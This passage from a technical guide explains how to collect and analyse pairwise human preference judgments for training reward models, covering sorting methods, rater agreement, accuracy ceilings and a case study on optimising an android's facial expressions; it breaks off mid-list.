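Automation saved about 20% at 100 items when the task was guessing the age of a face, where it makes sense. It is riskier when researchers hire raters because existing networks judge the quality badly, since CLIP's mistakes then go straight into the training data. *Learning semantic image quality for fetal ultrasound from noisy ranking annotation* (2024) uses a safer shortcut. The rater first orders small sets of images on one screen, and merging starts from these sets, which removes the earliest rounds.

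### What sorting assumes

Sorting assumes that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and uses this to fill in the pairs that nobody compared. One wrong answer can therefore produce many wrong training pairs. Suppose we merge two sorted lists of 50 items, and every item in the first list is better than every item in the second. If the rater compares the two top items and clicks the wrong one, the best item of the second list goes to first place instead of 51st. It is now ranked above all 50 items of the first list, which produces 50 wrong training pairs, and no later question can correct this.

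This is an extreme case, because the rater has to confuse the best item with an average one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters mostly make mistakes between items of similar quality, and swapping those items in the ranking does little harm. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, proved favourable guarantees for another sorting method, Quicksort, under this model. They recommend sorting the same items repeatedly. In their tests, this worked much better than comparing random pairs and matched far more complicated methods.

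Repetition also helps reveal inconsistent answers, which a merge sort hides. The sort skips every question whose answer follows from earlier ones, so the rater can never contradict an earlier answer, and even someone clicking at random produces a perfectly consistent ranking.

*CSAW-M* checks for contradictory answers during the sorting. To place a new X-ray in the sorted list, the expert compares it with two X-rays already there. If the expert ranks it above the higher one but below the lower one, the answers contradict each other and the search for its place stops. The experts tried to place these X-rays again at the end and usually succeeded.

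### Random pairs and pairs chosen by a model

Comparing random pairs is less efficient than sorting but more convenient. Many raters can work at once, the project can stop at any time, and contradictions show up in the data. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs for each group of 50 paintings. To check that this was enough, they had an AI model judge every pair. Scores from about half of its judgments had a correlation of 0.99 with scores from all of them, and accuracy levelled off well before that point. Human judgments may be noisier than the model's, so accurate scores could require more pairs.

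Another option is to pick the pairs that should teach the reward model most. For robot movement, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, meaning several reward models that start from different random weights, and asked raters about pairs on which the models disagreed. When the models all predict the same choice, a rater's answer probably adds little. Other methods calculate how much information each answer is expected to give. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) does this in batches that link all the items together, and reports more accurate scores than earlier methods.

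Methods that choose pairs adaptively need some answers to start from. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), which ranks video generators, therefore begins with a fixed set of pairs that covers the generators evenly, then chooses the rest adaptively.

A model can be uncertain about a pair because it lacks data or because the two outputs are almost equally good. In the second case, another answer is close to random. According to *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2023), the method of Mikhailiuk and colleagues favours pairs that are close in quality. *Dodgersort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty and reports 11–16% fewer human comparisons.

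In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested chosen questions against random ones by asking real people to rank six clips at a time. For a simulated Moon lander, choosing questions by expected information reached the same final result as random questions with about 35% fewer answers. For a real robot arm putting a banana on a shelf, the saving was only about 10%. In simulations, another popular selection rule did worse than random choice, and Myers and colleagues note that this rule tends to pick noisy questions that give little information. Hu and colleagues point out that choosing by ensemble disagreement has often barely beaten random choice in robot learning, which they blame on asking about clips that are no longer relevant to the policy.

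Sorting or random pairs are therefore a sensible start for a small project. Having the model choose the pairs is worth the extra work when each answer is expensive, but it still helps to keep some random pairs for comparison.

### More training pairs from each answer

Robot clips take time to watch, so researchers have used transitivity to get several training pairs from one answer. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues tried one version in which the rater compares each new clip with the previous clip, and another in which the rater compares it with the best clip so far. When a new clip beats the current best, it also beats the clips that had lost to that one, so the program adds those pairs without asking the rater.

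On average, 100 answers give about 139 training pairs when raters compare each clip with the previous one, and 192 when they compare it with the best so far. Raters also have fewer clips to watch, because a sequence of 100 comparisons contains 101 clips, while 100 separate pairs contain 200.

Always comparing new clips with the best one, rather than using separate pairs, raised the average reward in simulated walking and running by 29% and the average success rate in simulated manipulation tasks from 66% to 82%. After 800 answers under each method, a real robot arm placed a block successfully 51% of the time when trained with the best-clip comparisons and 34% of the time with separate pairs. In a study, 35 people rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average for comparing with the best clip and 2.20 for separate pairs. They said it was convenient to compare new clips with their favourite.

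*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds full ranked lists of clips. The rater compares a new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the new clip has a place. Each answer produced 11.3 training pairs on average, but the clips were less varied, because each answer added only about half a new clip on average, compared with two for separate pairs.

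Choi and colleagues' large improvement came from two changes. They used ranked lists, and they replaced the usual reward with its exponential, which Bradley called an item's worth and which stretches the differences between good clips. With 500 answers, ranked lists raised the average success rate across four simulated tasks from 30% to 40% with the usual reward, and from 49% to 73% with the exponential. Lists therefore helped with either reward, but much of the total improvement came from the exponential.

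In most of these tests, the rater was a program that answered from a known reward, so its answers were transitive. When Choi and colleagues flipped some answers at random, lists still performed better than separate pairs. Their test with human answers also favoured lists, though one of the paper's authors gave all the answers. Pairs inferred from the same answer are not independent evidence, so eleven of them give less information than eleven answers, and if the answer was wrong, several of the pairs may be wrong too. Lists are also slow to build with many raters, because each question depends on the previous answers.

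### Which answers to allow

Forcing raters to choose gets an answer for every pair, and if they split evenly, the votes show that the pair is close. But choosing between two identical outputs can be annoying, and with only one rater per pair, a guess looks the same as a firm preference. *WorldJen* (2026), a test of video generators, forces a choice but lets raters mark the winner as slightly, clearly or much better, so a rater who sees almost no difference can at least answer "slightly".

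*RAVEN-Eval* allows ties, as do Jang and colleagues. Ties are hard to handle in a sorted list because small differences add up. A may look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A is visibly better than C. Choi and colleagues assume this doesn't happen and put tied clips in one group. In their tests, the advantage of lists shrank as they counted more pairs as ties, so raters should probably use a tie only when they see no difference.

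It also helps to record whether a tie is between two failures or two better examples. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), another video test, counts these separately because most of its videos fail. RankNet treats both kinds of tie alike, but many ties between failures suggest that the collection needs better examples.

"Cannot compare" should be a separate answer from a tie. The experts for *CSAW-M* could discard pairs they couldn't reasonably judge, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left "can't tell" answers out of their data. But if annotators often give this answer for one type of output, dropping those pairs leaves the reward model with little evidence about that type.

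A more radical option is to collect scores and turn them into pairs. Liu and colleagues object that raters can find picking a winner burdensome, and that two clips can be compared only if somebody paired them. In their method, the rater scores each clip from 0 to 10, so any two scored clips can be compared. A bigger gap between scores gives a more confident training target, such as 0.995 for a gap of 8 points compared with 0.94 for a gap of 1. To keep scores consistent, the screen shows similar clips that the rater has already scored, and the rater can correct old scores. These steps reduce the problems with rating scales but don't remove them.

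### Showing a pair

Raters can see two images side by side and look back and forth between them. Two recordings have to play one after the other, so the rater compares the second with a memory of the first. Short recordings and a replay button make this easier. Videos can play together, but the rater may miss something in one while watching the other. Robot clips should be the same length and start from the same situation, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume. Otherwise, raters may prefer a clip because it had an easier start.

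*WorldJen* hides the names of the generators and randomly places the two videos in each pair on the left and right. This stops a habit of clicking left from favouring one generator, although the habit still adds noise. For sound, the playing order should also be random, since it can affect the choice. *WorldJen* locks the buttons until both videos are playing. With sound, it would be better to lock them until both recordings have finished, because a fault may come in the last word.

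Raters also need checking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people understood the task and were paying attention. In their wording experiment, they replaced anyone who failed. For *HPSv3*, applicants had to answer at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly, which someone guessing would do only 0.6% of the time. The correct answers were those of 20 professional artists, so the test may also have excluded attentive people with different tastes. *HPSv3* then kept only pairs on which its raters agreed with over 95% confidence, which removes careless answers but also many close pairs. For judgments of taste, pairs in which one output is plainly broken are a safer test of attention.

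### A budget for a small project

Suppose we want to rank 100 images with five raters, a number that should really depend on how far raters agree. The experienced technician in Jang's study took about 3 seconds per comparison when sorting, so 5 seconds is a reasonable allowance for ordinary raters and loading time. For recordings that last 5 seconds each, 14 seconds allows for playing both, a short pause and a decision. If every rater does the full set of comparisons, the totals are:

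| Plan | Comparisons per rater | Images, total hours | Recordings, total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 34 | 96 |
| Random pairs | 1,000 | 7 | 19 |
| Merge sort, at most | 573 | 4 | 11 |

Merge sort is the cheapest and gives a full ranking from each rater, but it needs a separate check for consistency. We can add 57 repeated pairs with left and right swapped. We should also save 100 comparisons per rater for the end of the project, to test new outputs against old ones. For images, each rater's time is then:

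- instructions and practice: 10 minutes
- sorting: 573 comparisons, 48 minutes
- repeated pairs: 57 comparisons, 5 minutes
- final test: 100 comparisons, 8 minutes

Ranking 100 images takes about 71 minutes per rater, or 6 hours in total. Each rater's ranking gives 4,950 pairs, some of which should be kept for testing. It is better to hold back 20 whole images than 20% of the pairs, because the answer to a held-back pair could often be inferred from the training pairs by transitivity. This leaves 3,160 pairs among the other 80 images for training and 190 pairs among the 20 for testing. With recordings, the same plan takes 3 hours per rater and 15 hours in total, so it needs several sessions.

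## How far raters agree, and what that allows a model to learn

Five raters ranking the same 100 images will probably produce five different rankings. Some of the differences are mistakes, which average out with more answers. Others come from differences in taste, which no single score can represent. Disagreement also limits the measured accuracy of any reward model, so it is worth measuring how much raters disagree before training one.

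### Why answers conflict

A rater who prefers voice A to voice B on Monday and B to A on Friday may have changed their mind, perhaps after tiring of A's cheerfulness. Or the voices may be so similar that both answers were close to random. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes an answer as a random sample from a distribution of possible answers, and notes that researchers typically assume this distribution stays the same during a session. One way to check that assumption is to ask the same question several times. Answers of A, A, A, B, B, B suggest a changed mind, while A, B, A, A, B, A look more like random error.

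Random error shrinks the gaps between scores, but the order stays right as long as raters choose the better output more than half the time. Christiano and colleagues built a fixed 10% rate of random answers into their reward model for robot movement. A change in a rater's preferences can do more damage than random error. If a rater picks A 80% of the time in the first half of a project and B 80% of the time in the second half, each is chosen 50% of the time overall. The model then gives A and B equal scores, even though the rater had a clear preference in each half.

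A change that shifts the ratings of all outputs equally does no harm, because their order stays the same. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) had 145 people rate 20 abstract paintings before and after comparing them in pairs. The average rating rose from −0.32 to 0.56 on a scale from −10 to 10, possibly because the paintings had become familiar. But the paintings' average ratings before and after correlated at 0.92, so their order hardly changed.

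Differences in taste are harder to see in the scores. If half the raters always prefer A to B and the other half always prefer B to A, the model gives A and B equal scores, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart. If half the raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. All three outputs then get the same score, even though B is nobody's last choice and A and C are each the last choice of half the raters. If one group is larger, the scores rank the outputs in that group's order.

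In a cycle, raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that this can happen systematically when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, smile A might beat smile B because it is warmer, B might beat C because it is more symmetrical, and C might beat A because it is less exaggerated.

A group's preferences can also form a cycle when every member is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the outputs A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As before, RankNet's best fit is three equal scores, because each output's win and loss cancel out. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if they are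 transitive.

### How often preferences form cycles

Random error also produces cycles. Two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three pairs in a triple are cycles, so a rater who guesses on all three pairs will produce a cycle about a quarter of the time.

Kattner and Gast tested for cycles directly by having each person compare all 190 pairs of 20 paintings. Twenty paintings make 1,140 sets of three, so someone clicking at random would produce about 285 cycles. The average was 39. In a second experiment, with 20 photographs of faces, it was 53. In both experiments, people were consistent on more than 95% of the sets of three, on average.

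They also checked the pooled choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. There are three versions of what transitivity might require:

- weak: at least 50% prefer A to C
- moderate: at least 60% do
- strong: at least 70% do

The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong version, and here it predicts 78%. In each experiment, only 2 of the 1,140 triples broke the weak version, no more than expected by chance. About 18% broke the strong version, but small errors in the percentages can easily cause that when items are close. For the paintings, the Bradley–Terry model fitted the choices well.

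The single-scale model did not fit the choices between faces when Kattner and Gast pooled men's and women's answers, but it did fit each group separately. The pooled fit probably failed at least partly because one scale had to cover two sets of tastes, although a bad fit is also harder to detect in smaller groups. Another model, which treated the gender of the face as an extra quality, fitted the pooled choices.

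*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) measures how cyclic a set of preferences is by splitting it into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part that they can't. In the earlier example, raters prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.6 but split evenly between A and C, so the log odds are 0.41, 0.41 and 0. If scores could fully explain these preferences, the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would sum to zero. They sum to 0.81, so the cyclic part is a third of that, 0.27, for each pair. Removing it leaves score gaps of 0.14, 0.14 and 0.27, which give the same predictions as RankNet's best fit.

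Evidence from text also suggests that cycles are uncommon. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that pooled choices between documents were transitive for 96% of triples when raters had to pick a winner, but for only 75% when they could declare a tie. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) found that adding a cyclic component to a reward model for language models raised its average accuracy on a benchmark by 0.85 points, to 70.95%. For most projects, noise and differing tastes are probably bigger problems than cycles.

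### Noise or taste

We can tell noise from differences in taste by asking each rater the same questions twice. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* did this with ratings of unfamiliar faces. When people rated gender, their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.87, and the correlation between different people was 0.79. When they rated how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37.

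The correlation between one person's two sets of answers reflects everything stable in that person's judgment, including private taste, while the correlation between two people's answers reflects only the standard they share. Dividing the second correlation by the first gives a rough estimate of how much of the stable judgment is shared, which is 91% for gender but only 60% for dominance. Collecting more answers from the same rater would not remove the other 40% for dominance.

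Tastes in voices vary a lot. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, had 62 people rate how much they liked recordings of 22 trained singers. The correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's was 0.36 for ordinary speech, 0.54 for speech addressed to a baby, and between 0.40 and 0.51 for three styles of singing. Average ratings of a singer's ordinary speech were almost uncorrelated (−0.07) with those of the same singer's speech addressed to a baby, so a reward model trained on one speaking style may not predict preferences in another.

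Much of the research on robot movement uses a program as the rater, which leaves no human agreement to measure, so I use ratings of dance as a rough substitute. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* reports average correlations of 0.31 to 0.43 for dance clips, using the same measure as Bruder and colleagues. It compares these with earlier figures for still images, which were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. Raters may agree more about robots that have a job to do, because failures such as dropping a block are easy to see. Agreement on which of two successful movements looks more natural could be closer to the figures for dance.

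For generated images, agreement depends on how we count ties. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three raters compared the same 400 pairs. When two raters both picked an image, they picked the same one 83.8% of the time. When ties counted as an answer, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues found that some of their experts never called a tie, while others called one for up to 26% of pairs. They also found that experts who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

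Even a factual question doesn't guarantee agreement. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), raters checked which of two images fitted the details of a prompt, and the researchers had designed one image to be correct and the other to be wrong. The average kappa was 0.68, and it ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 depending on which two raters they compared. (This was a weighted kappa, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.49.)

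### How many raters an average needs

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. They took 100 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations, each with two answers, and had a speech synthesiser read the answers aloud in one voice. Of the 94 people in the final sample, 46 heard the answers and 48 read them. For each of about 20 prompts, each person rated both answers on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, then picked a winner or declared a tie. About nine people rated each answer.

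Listeners used the slider to judge the content of the spoken answer and rated its sound separately. The results therefore don't show how well people agree on which of two voices sounds more natural.

Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than from the raters or noise. For a single rater, it was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. The differences between audio and text were not statistically significant.

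The Spearman–Brown formula connects these numbers. Call the variance that comes from the answers S and all the other variance N. The reliability of one rater is r = S/(S + N). Averaging *k* independent raters leaves S alone and divides N by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

R = S / (S + N/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.312 and the study's average of 9.2 listeners per answer, R is 0.81, as reported. Solving for *k*, a reliability of 0.9 requires 0.9 × 0.688 / (0.1 × 0.312) = 19.8, or about 20, listeners per answer. For text, the same reliability requires 29 readers.

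| Raters per answer | Reliability, audio | Reliability, text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A reliability of 0.9 means that another 20 people from the same population would give similar averages. Individual raters can still disagree with each other, because averaging removes private taste along with the noise. In the ratings of image beauty reported in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the correlation between two people was 0.40 on average, while the correlation between the averages of two random halves of the raters was 0.976.

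Average ratings can also be reliable when the choice of winner is not. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, a single rater picked the same winner as the whole panel for only about 60% of prompts, compared with 50% by guessing. This is probably because the reliability of 0.81 covers all 200 answers, including differences between prompts. If both answers to one prompt are good and both answers to another are bad, raters can roughly agree on all four ratings and still disagree about which answer wins each pair. For comparisons, it is therefore better to measure how often raters make the same choice.

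The panels of listeners and readers preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is not significantly different from chance. This low agreement could be mostly noise, so it doesn't show that hearing an answer changes which one people prefer. When Broukhim and colleagues split each panel into random halves for 30 of the prompts, the two halves picked the same winner only 56% of the time for listeners and 54% for readers.

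There is better evidence that listening matters for some prompts. The study's statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when the effect of listening could differ between prompts. When the prompt asked for an interesting fact about fishes, readers preferred an answer with three facts, while listeners preferred one with a single fact. This was the largest difference among the 100 prompts, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

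People also gave higher ratings to whichever answer came second, by an estimated 2.6 points, whether they heard or read the answers. Even when the order is random, this adds noise to each choice. Listeners could replay the first recording after hearing the second, but they did so in only 23% of trials.

### Unanimous and split votes

In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 20 native Japanese speakers listen to an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, then choose the better version overall, with no ties allowed. The raters considered pronunciation, audio faults, and how well each version matched the original speaker, emotion and timing. Most comparisons got three votes. In the test set, 160 of these were unanimous and 116 split 2–1, so two randomly chosen raters agreed 72% of the time.

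Huo and colleagues report a human agreement of 85.8%, which is how often a random member of a three-person panel agrees with the panel's majority. A member always agrees when the vote is unanimous and agrees two-thirds of the time when it splits. This measure inflates agreement because each person's vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. Even three people flipping coins would get 75%, since they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2–1 otherwise.

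The 85.8% is not a strict ceiling for a model either, because a model could predict the majority better than a typical rater does. Huo and colleagues therefore call it a reference. They trained several models to choose between the two recordings and compared their choices with the majority's:

| Training method | All comparisons | Unanimous | Split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written verdicts | 69.5% | 81.8% | 52.2% |
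| The same, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 85.7% | 52.2% |
| Learning from a larger model | 73.8% | 87.3% | 54.7% |
| Learning from another model, then reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 85.9% | 56.9% |

These models take both recordings as input, unlike a reward model that scores one output at a time, but noisy labels affect both kinds of model in the same way. On comparisons where listeners split 2–1, the models did little better than guessing, partly because a 2–1 vote is no more reliable than a single vote. If a share *p* of all listeners prefers A, the chance of a 2–1 vote for A is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance of a 2–1 vote for B is 3p(1 − p)². Among split votes, A therefore wins with probability *p*. If 60% of listeners prefer A, even a model that always predicts A will match only 60% of the split votes.

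The models' mistakes aren't all due to the raters, since most of the training labels came from another AI model that Huo and colleagues had calibrated on about 300 human-labelled comparisons. But a second test, with Spanish recordings, also suggests that rater disagreement accounts for some of the mistakes. Its raters split 2–1 more often than they were unanimous. A model trained only on Spanish scored 66.0% on the Spanish test and 70.9% on the Japanese one, which suggests that the Spanish labels were harder to predict.

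### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose that raters split 90–10 on half the test pairs and 60–40 on the other half, and that we compare the model with one vote per pair. The best strategy is to predict the more popular output every time. This matches 90% of the votes on the clear pairs and 60% on the close ones, so no model can expect to match more than 75% overall. An accuracy of 72% would be excellent, and 85% on a large test set would be a reason to look for a mistake. The average RankNet loss can't go below 0.50 on these pairs.

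The ceiling rises if the test labels come from a majority of several votes. With three votes per pair it is 81%, and with nine it is 87%. A pairwise accuracy therefore means little unless we know how many votes went into each label. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRAMA-Eval*, show the effect with an AI model that compares dramatic speech. Depending on the question, it agreed with individual raters 65–73% of the time and with their consensus 66–82% of the time. (They gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and left out cases in which no two raters agreed.)

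In practice, we don't know the true split for each pair, but two votes per pair are enough to estimate a range. If two raters agree on a share *a* of the pairs, the ceiling for single votes lies between

a and ½ + ½√(2a − 1).

For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is lowest when raters all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and highest when all pairs are equally disputed. For the 72% agreement in the Japanese speech test, the ceiling is between 72% and 83%. For the 83.8% agreement on generated images, which excludes pairs that either rater called a tie, it is between 84% and 91%.

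All of this assumes that the model's input doesn't identify the rater. If a 60–40 split comes from two groups with firm but opposite tastes, a model given each rater's group could predict every vote. If the split comes from random error, adding the rater's identity doesn't help.

### Testing on new items

A model's test accuracy can also be misleadingly high when the test items appear in the training data. Suppose we have one rater's ranking of 100 images, train on a random 80% of the 4,950 pairs and test on the rest. Each image then appears in about 79 training pairs. A program that ignored the pictures and stored a separate score for each file name could work out almost the whole ranking from these pairs. It would do very well on the test but could not score a new image. A large network can memorise images in much the same way.

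The solution is to hold out whole items, as in the earlier budget, so that neither member of a test pair appears in training. We then have to leave out or separately report the 1,600 pairs that combine one of the 80 training images with one of the 20 test images.

Related items should also stay in the same part of the data. Huo and colleagues kept all recordings of the same speaker together because a model could otherwise learn to recognise the speaker. Overlapping clips from one robot recording should also stay together. We also need to hold out raters to test whether the model works for new people.

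A test that reuses a few items in many pairs is less precise than one with the same number of unrelated pairs. If a network gives 20 images random scores, its accuracy on their 190 pairs averages 50%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 190 unrelated pairs. About one such network in 40 would score above 66%, so we need to know the number of held-out items to interpret any result, even a perfect rank correlation like the one in the android study. Repeating the training five times, with a different 20 images held out each time, tests the method on all 100.

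### What to do about disagreement

The simplest way to handle disagreement between raters is to collect more votes per pair. But in training, a vote on a new pair often helps more than another vote on an old one, because it also gives the network new outputs to learn from. Test pairs need repeated votes so that we can estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach. I would start with one or two votes per training pair and at least five per test pair.

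Broukhim and colleagues suggest using an AI model to decide which prompts need extra votes. When the model's ratings of the two answers were far apart, a single person matched the panel's winner for 76–78% of prompts, compared with 49–52% when the ratings were closest. They propose using two raters instead of three for the clear cases, which cuts the cost of those prompts by a third. This risks having fewer people check the cases where the AI model is confidently wrong. AI models can also underestimate how often people see no difference. When Huo and colleagues asked about specific qualities such as emotion and timing, raters answered "tie" 55% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 20%.

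Another option is to train on soft labels, such as the earlier target of 0.7 for a 7–3 vote. With few votes, the raw share is too extreme, since a 3–0 vote gives a target of 1 even though a fourth rater might well have disagreed. Adding one imaginary vote to each side turns 3–0 into 0.8 and 2–1 into 0.6. Soft labels record how much raters disagree but not why, so a target of 0.5 can mean either indifference or two opposed groups.

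Many projects drop disputed pairs or call them ties. *HPSv3* had 9 to 19 experts score each image and set an agreement threshold of 0.9. For *TIT-Score* (2025), 15 raters compared each pair, and an image won if at least eight of them expressed a preference and at least 75% of those chose it. An image could therefore win by six votes to two while seven raters called a tie, so a "strong consensus" may include only 40% of the raters. The most experienced reviewers settled contentious cases, which became ties if they remained unclear.

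Dropping disputed pairs removes careless answers, but it also makes the model look better than it is. If we remove the 60–40 pairs from the earlier example, the accuracy ceiling rises from 75% to 90% without any change to the model. The remaining pairs also make raters seem more certain than they are, so the model learns score gaps that are too large. As a generator improves, its outputs may become harder to tell apart, and a model trained only on easy pairs has had the least training on such close comparisons. If disputed pairs must be removed from the training data, they should at least stay in the test set, with results reported separately for clear and close pairs.

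None of these methods helps when raters want different things. In that case, we need information about the raters. We could train a separate model for each group, as Kattner and Gast did for men and women, or one network that takes the output and the rater's group as inputs. In the earlier example with opposite rankings, either approach would show that B is acceptable to both groups while A and C each please only one. Somebody still has to decide whether the generator should produce B for everyone or give each group its favourite.

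Modelling each person separately needs a lot of data. *PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts a person's taste in art style, colour and other visual elements from a few images that the person likes or dislikes. A few images are enough because the model has learned from many other users how such elements shape preferences. But real data on individual tastes were so scarce that the researchers created 80,000 simulated users with assigned preferences. Real people's tastes are probably less tidy, so success with simulated users is only weak evidence that the method works for real people.

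A project with five raters is too small for any of this, but it can still check whether one score suits everyone. It can train the model five times, leaving out a different rater each time, and compare the model's accuracy on that rater's choices with how consistently the rater answers repeated pairs. If the model predicts a consistent rater's choices badly, that rater's taste probably differs from the others'.

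## A complete example: facial expressions for an android

RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, developed Nikola, an android head with a child's face. Of the 35 air-powered actuators under its silicone skin, 29 move the face, three move the eyes and three move the head. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model called HAPI (Human Affective Pairwise Impressions) on people's comparisons of Nikola's expressions, then used its scores to search for stronger ones. The study covers the whole process, ending with a survey of new people, but several of its design choices limit what the results can show.

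### The classifier-guided smiles

In *An Android for Emotional Interaction*, Sato, Namba and colleagues (2022) based Nikola's first expressions on the facial movements that the psychologist Paul Ekman linked to each emotion, and an expert adjusted the settings by hand. These "prototype" faces were convincing for positive emotions but less so for negative ones.

Yang, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Facial Expressions of an Android Robot Effectively*, replaced the expert with an automatic search. The search scored expressions with ResMaskNet, a network that sorts photos of human faces into seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. For each target emotion, the system moved Nikola's face, took a photo and recorded the probability ResMaskNet gave that emotion. It made 100 attempts per emotion, which took about 35 minutes.

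The search raised ResMaskNet's score for all six emotions. Forty people then rated photos of the expert's faces and the search's best faces on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the search's faces significantly higher than the expert's for anger, disgust, sadness and surprise, but significantly lower for happiness. The difference for fear was not significant. Across the photos in the survey, those with higher ResMaskNet scores for happiness or fear tended to get lower ratings from people for that emotion.

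Yang and colleagues suggested that ResMaskNet was working outside its training data, since it had been trained on human faces, not android ones, and that the people who labelled those faces may have read emotions differently from the Japanese participants. The search relied on ResMaskNet to judge which of several smiles looked happiest, and it did this poorly. The negative correlation doesn't mean that ResMaskNet can't distinguish a smile from a scowl, because the survey included only the expert's faces and the best ones from the search.

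### Bayesian optimisation

Each of Nikola's actuators accepts a whole number from 0 to 255. The 2023 system used only 24 of them, leaving the head and eyes still, and gave matching actuators on the left and right the same value. That left 14 numbers to choose, with about 5 × 10^33 possible combinations. Gradient descent doesn't work here because nobody has a formula for how air pressure and silicone turn a command into the expression seen in a photo.

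Bayesian optimisation is a way to find high values of a function when each evaluation is expensive. It works like this:

1. Try a few settings and record their scores.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use the predictions to choose the most promising setting to try next.
4. Try it, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

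When the attempts run out, the setting with the highest recorded score wins.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, in which the scores of any group of settings follow a joint normal distribution. Similar settings have strongly correlated scores, so a result for one setting gives a lot of information about similar settings and little about very different ones.

Suppose we start out expecting a score of 0.5 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the first attempt scores 0.9. If another setting's score has a correlation of ρ with the first one's, the new prediction is

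mean = 0.5 + ρ × (0.9 − 0.5), standard deviation = 0.2 × √(1 − ρ²).

For a nearby setting with ρ = 0.9, this gives a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.09. For a distant setting with ρ = 0.1, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.20.

The nearby setting looks better, but we know much less about the distant one. An acquisition function decides between them. Nikola's system used the upper confidence bound, which adds the mean to β times the standard deviation, where β controls how adventurous the search is. With β = 2, the nearby setting wins by 1.03 to 0.94. With β = 3, the distant setting wins by 1.14 to 1.12. (The 2023 paper prints the formula with a minus sign, which suits a search for the lowest value.)

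HAPI's search followed the same procedure with a different score. It made 300 attempts per emotion in about 20 minutes. Yang and colleagues describe Nikola as having 35 degrees of freedom, but since they followed the earlier method, the search probably still covered only 14. They kept the camera's position, exposure and white balance fixed so that only the face could change the score.

### From 100 faces to a score

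Yang and colleagues picked 100 varied faces from the earlier search by comparing photos pixel by pixel. Pixel differences are a rough measure of variety, because a slight lift at the corners of the mouth changes few pixels but can change the expression a lot.

Five students and a research assistant each sorted the faces once for each of the six emotions, making 36 merge sorts in total. They chose the "stronger" expression in each pair. A sort took up to 573 comparisons, so each rater made up to 3,438 choices.

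Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each emotion. A program crops the face from the photo and passes it to two networks. One is ResMaskNet, whose weights are frozen to preserve its training on 28,709 photos of human faces. The other is ResNet34, a standard image network whose weights can change during training. A final layer turns the combined features into seven numbers, one for each of ResMaskNet's categories. Both photos in a pair go through the same weights, and training minimises the RankNet loss.

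Freezing one branch makes sense with so little data. ResNet34 has more than 20 million weights, and each round of training used only 80 different faces. A network that size could memorise those faces, however many pairs they make. The frozen branch at least supplies features that already work for human faces.

### A limit on the predicted probabilities

RankNet's scores can take any value, but HAPI's can't. Its last step is a softmax, which turns the seven numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The score *s* is the share for the target emotion, and the model applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores. This limits what it can predict:

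1. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.
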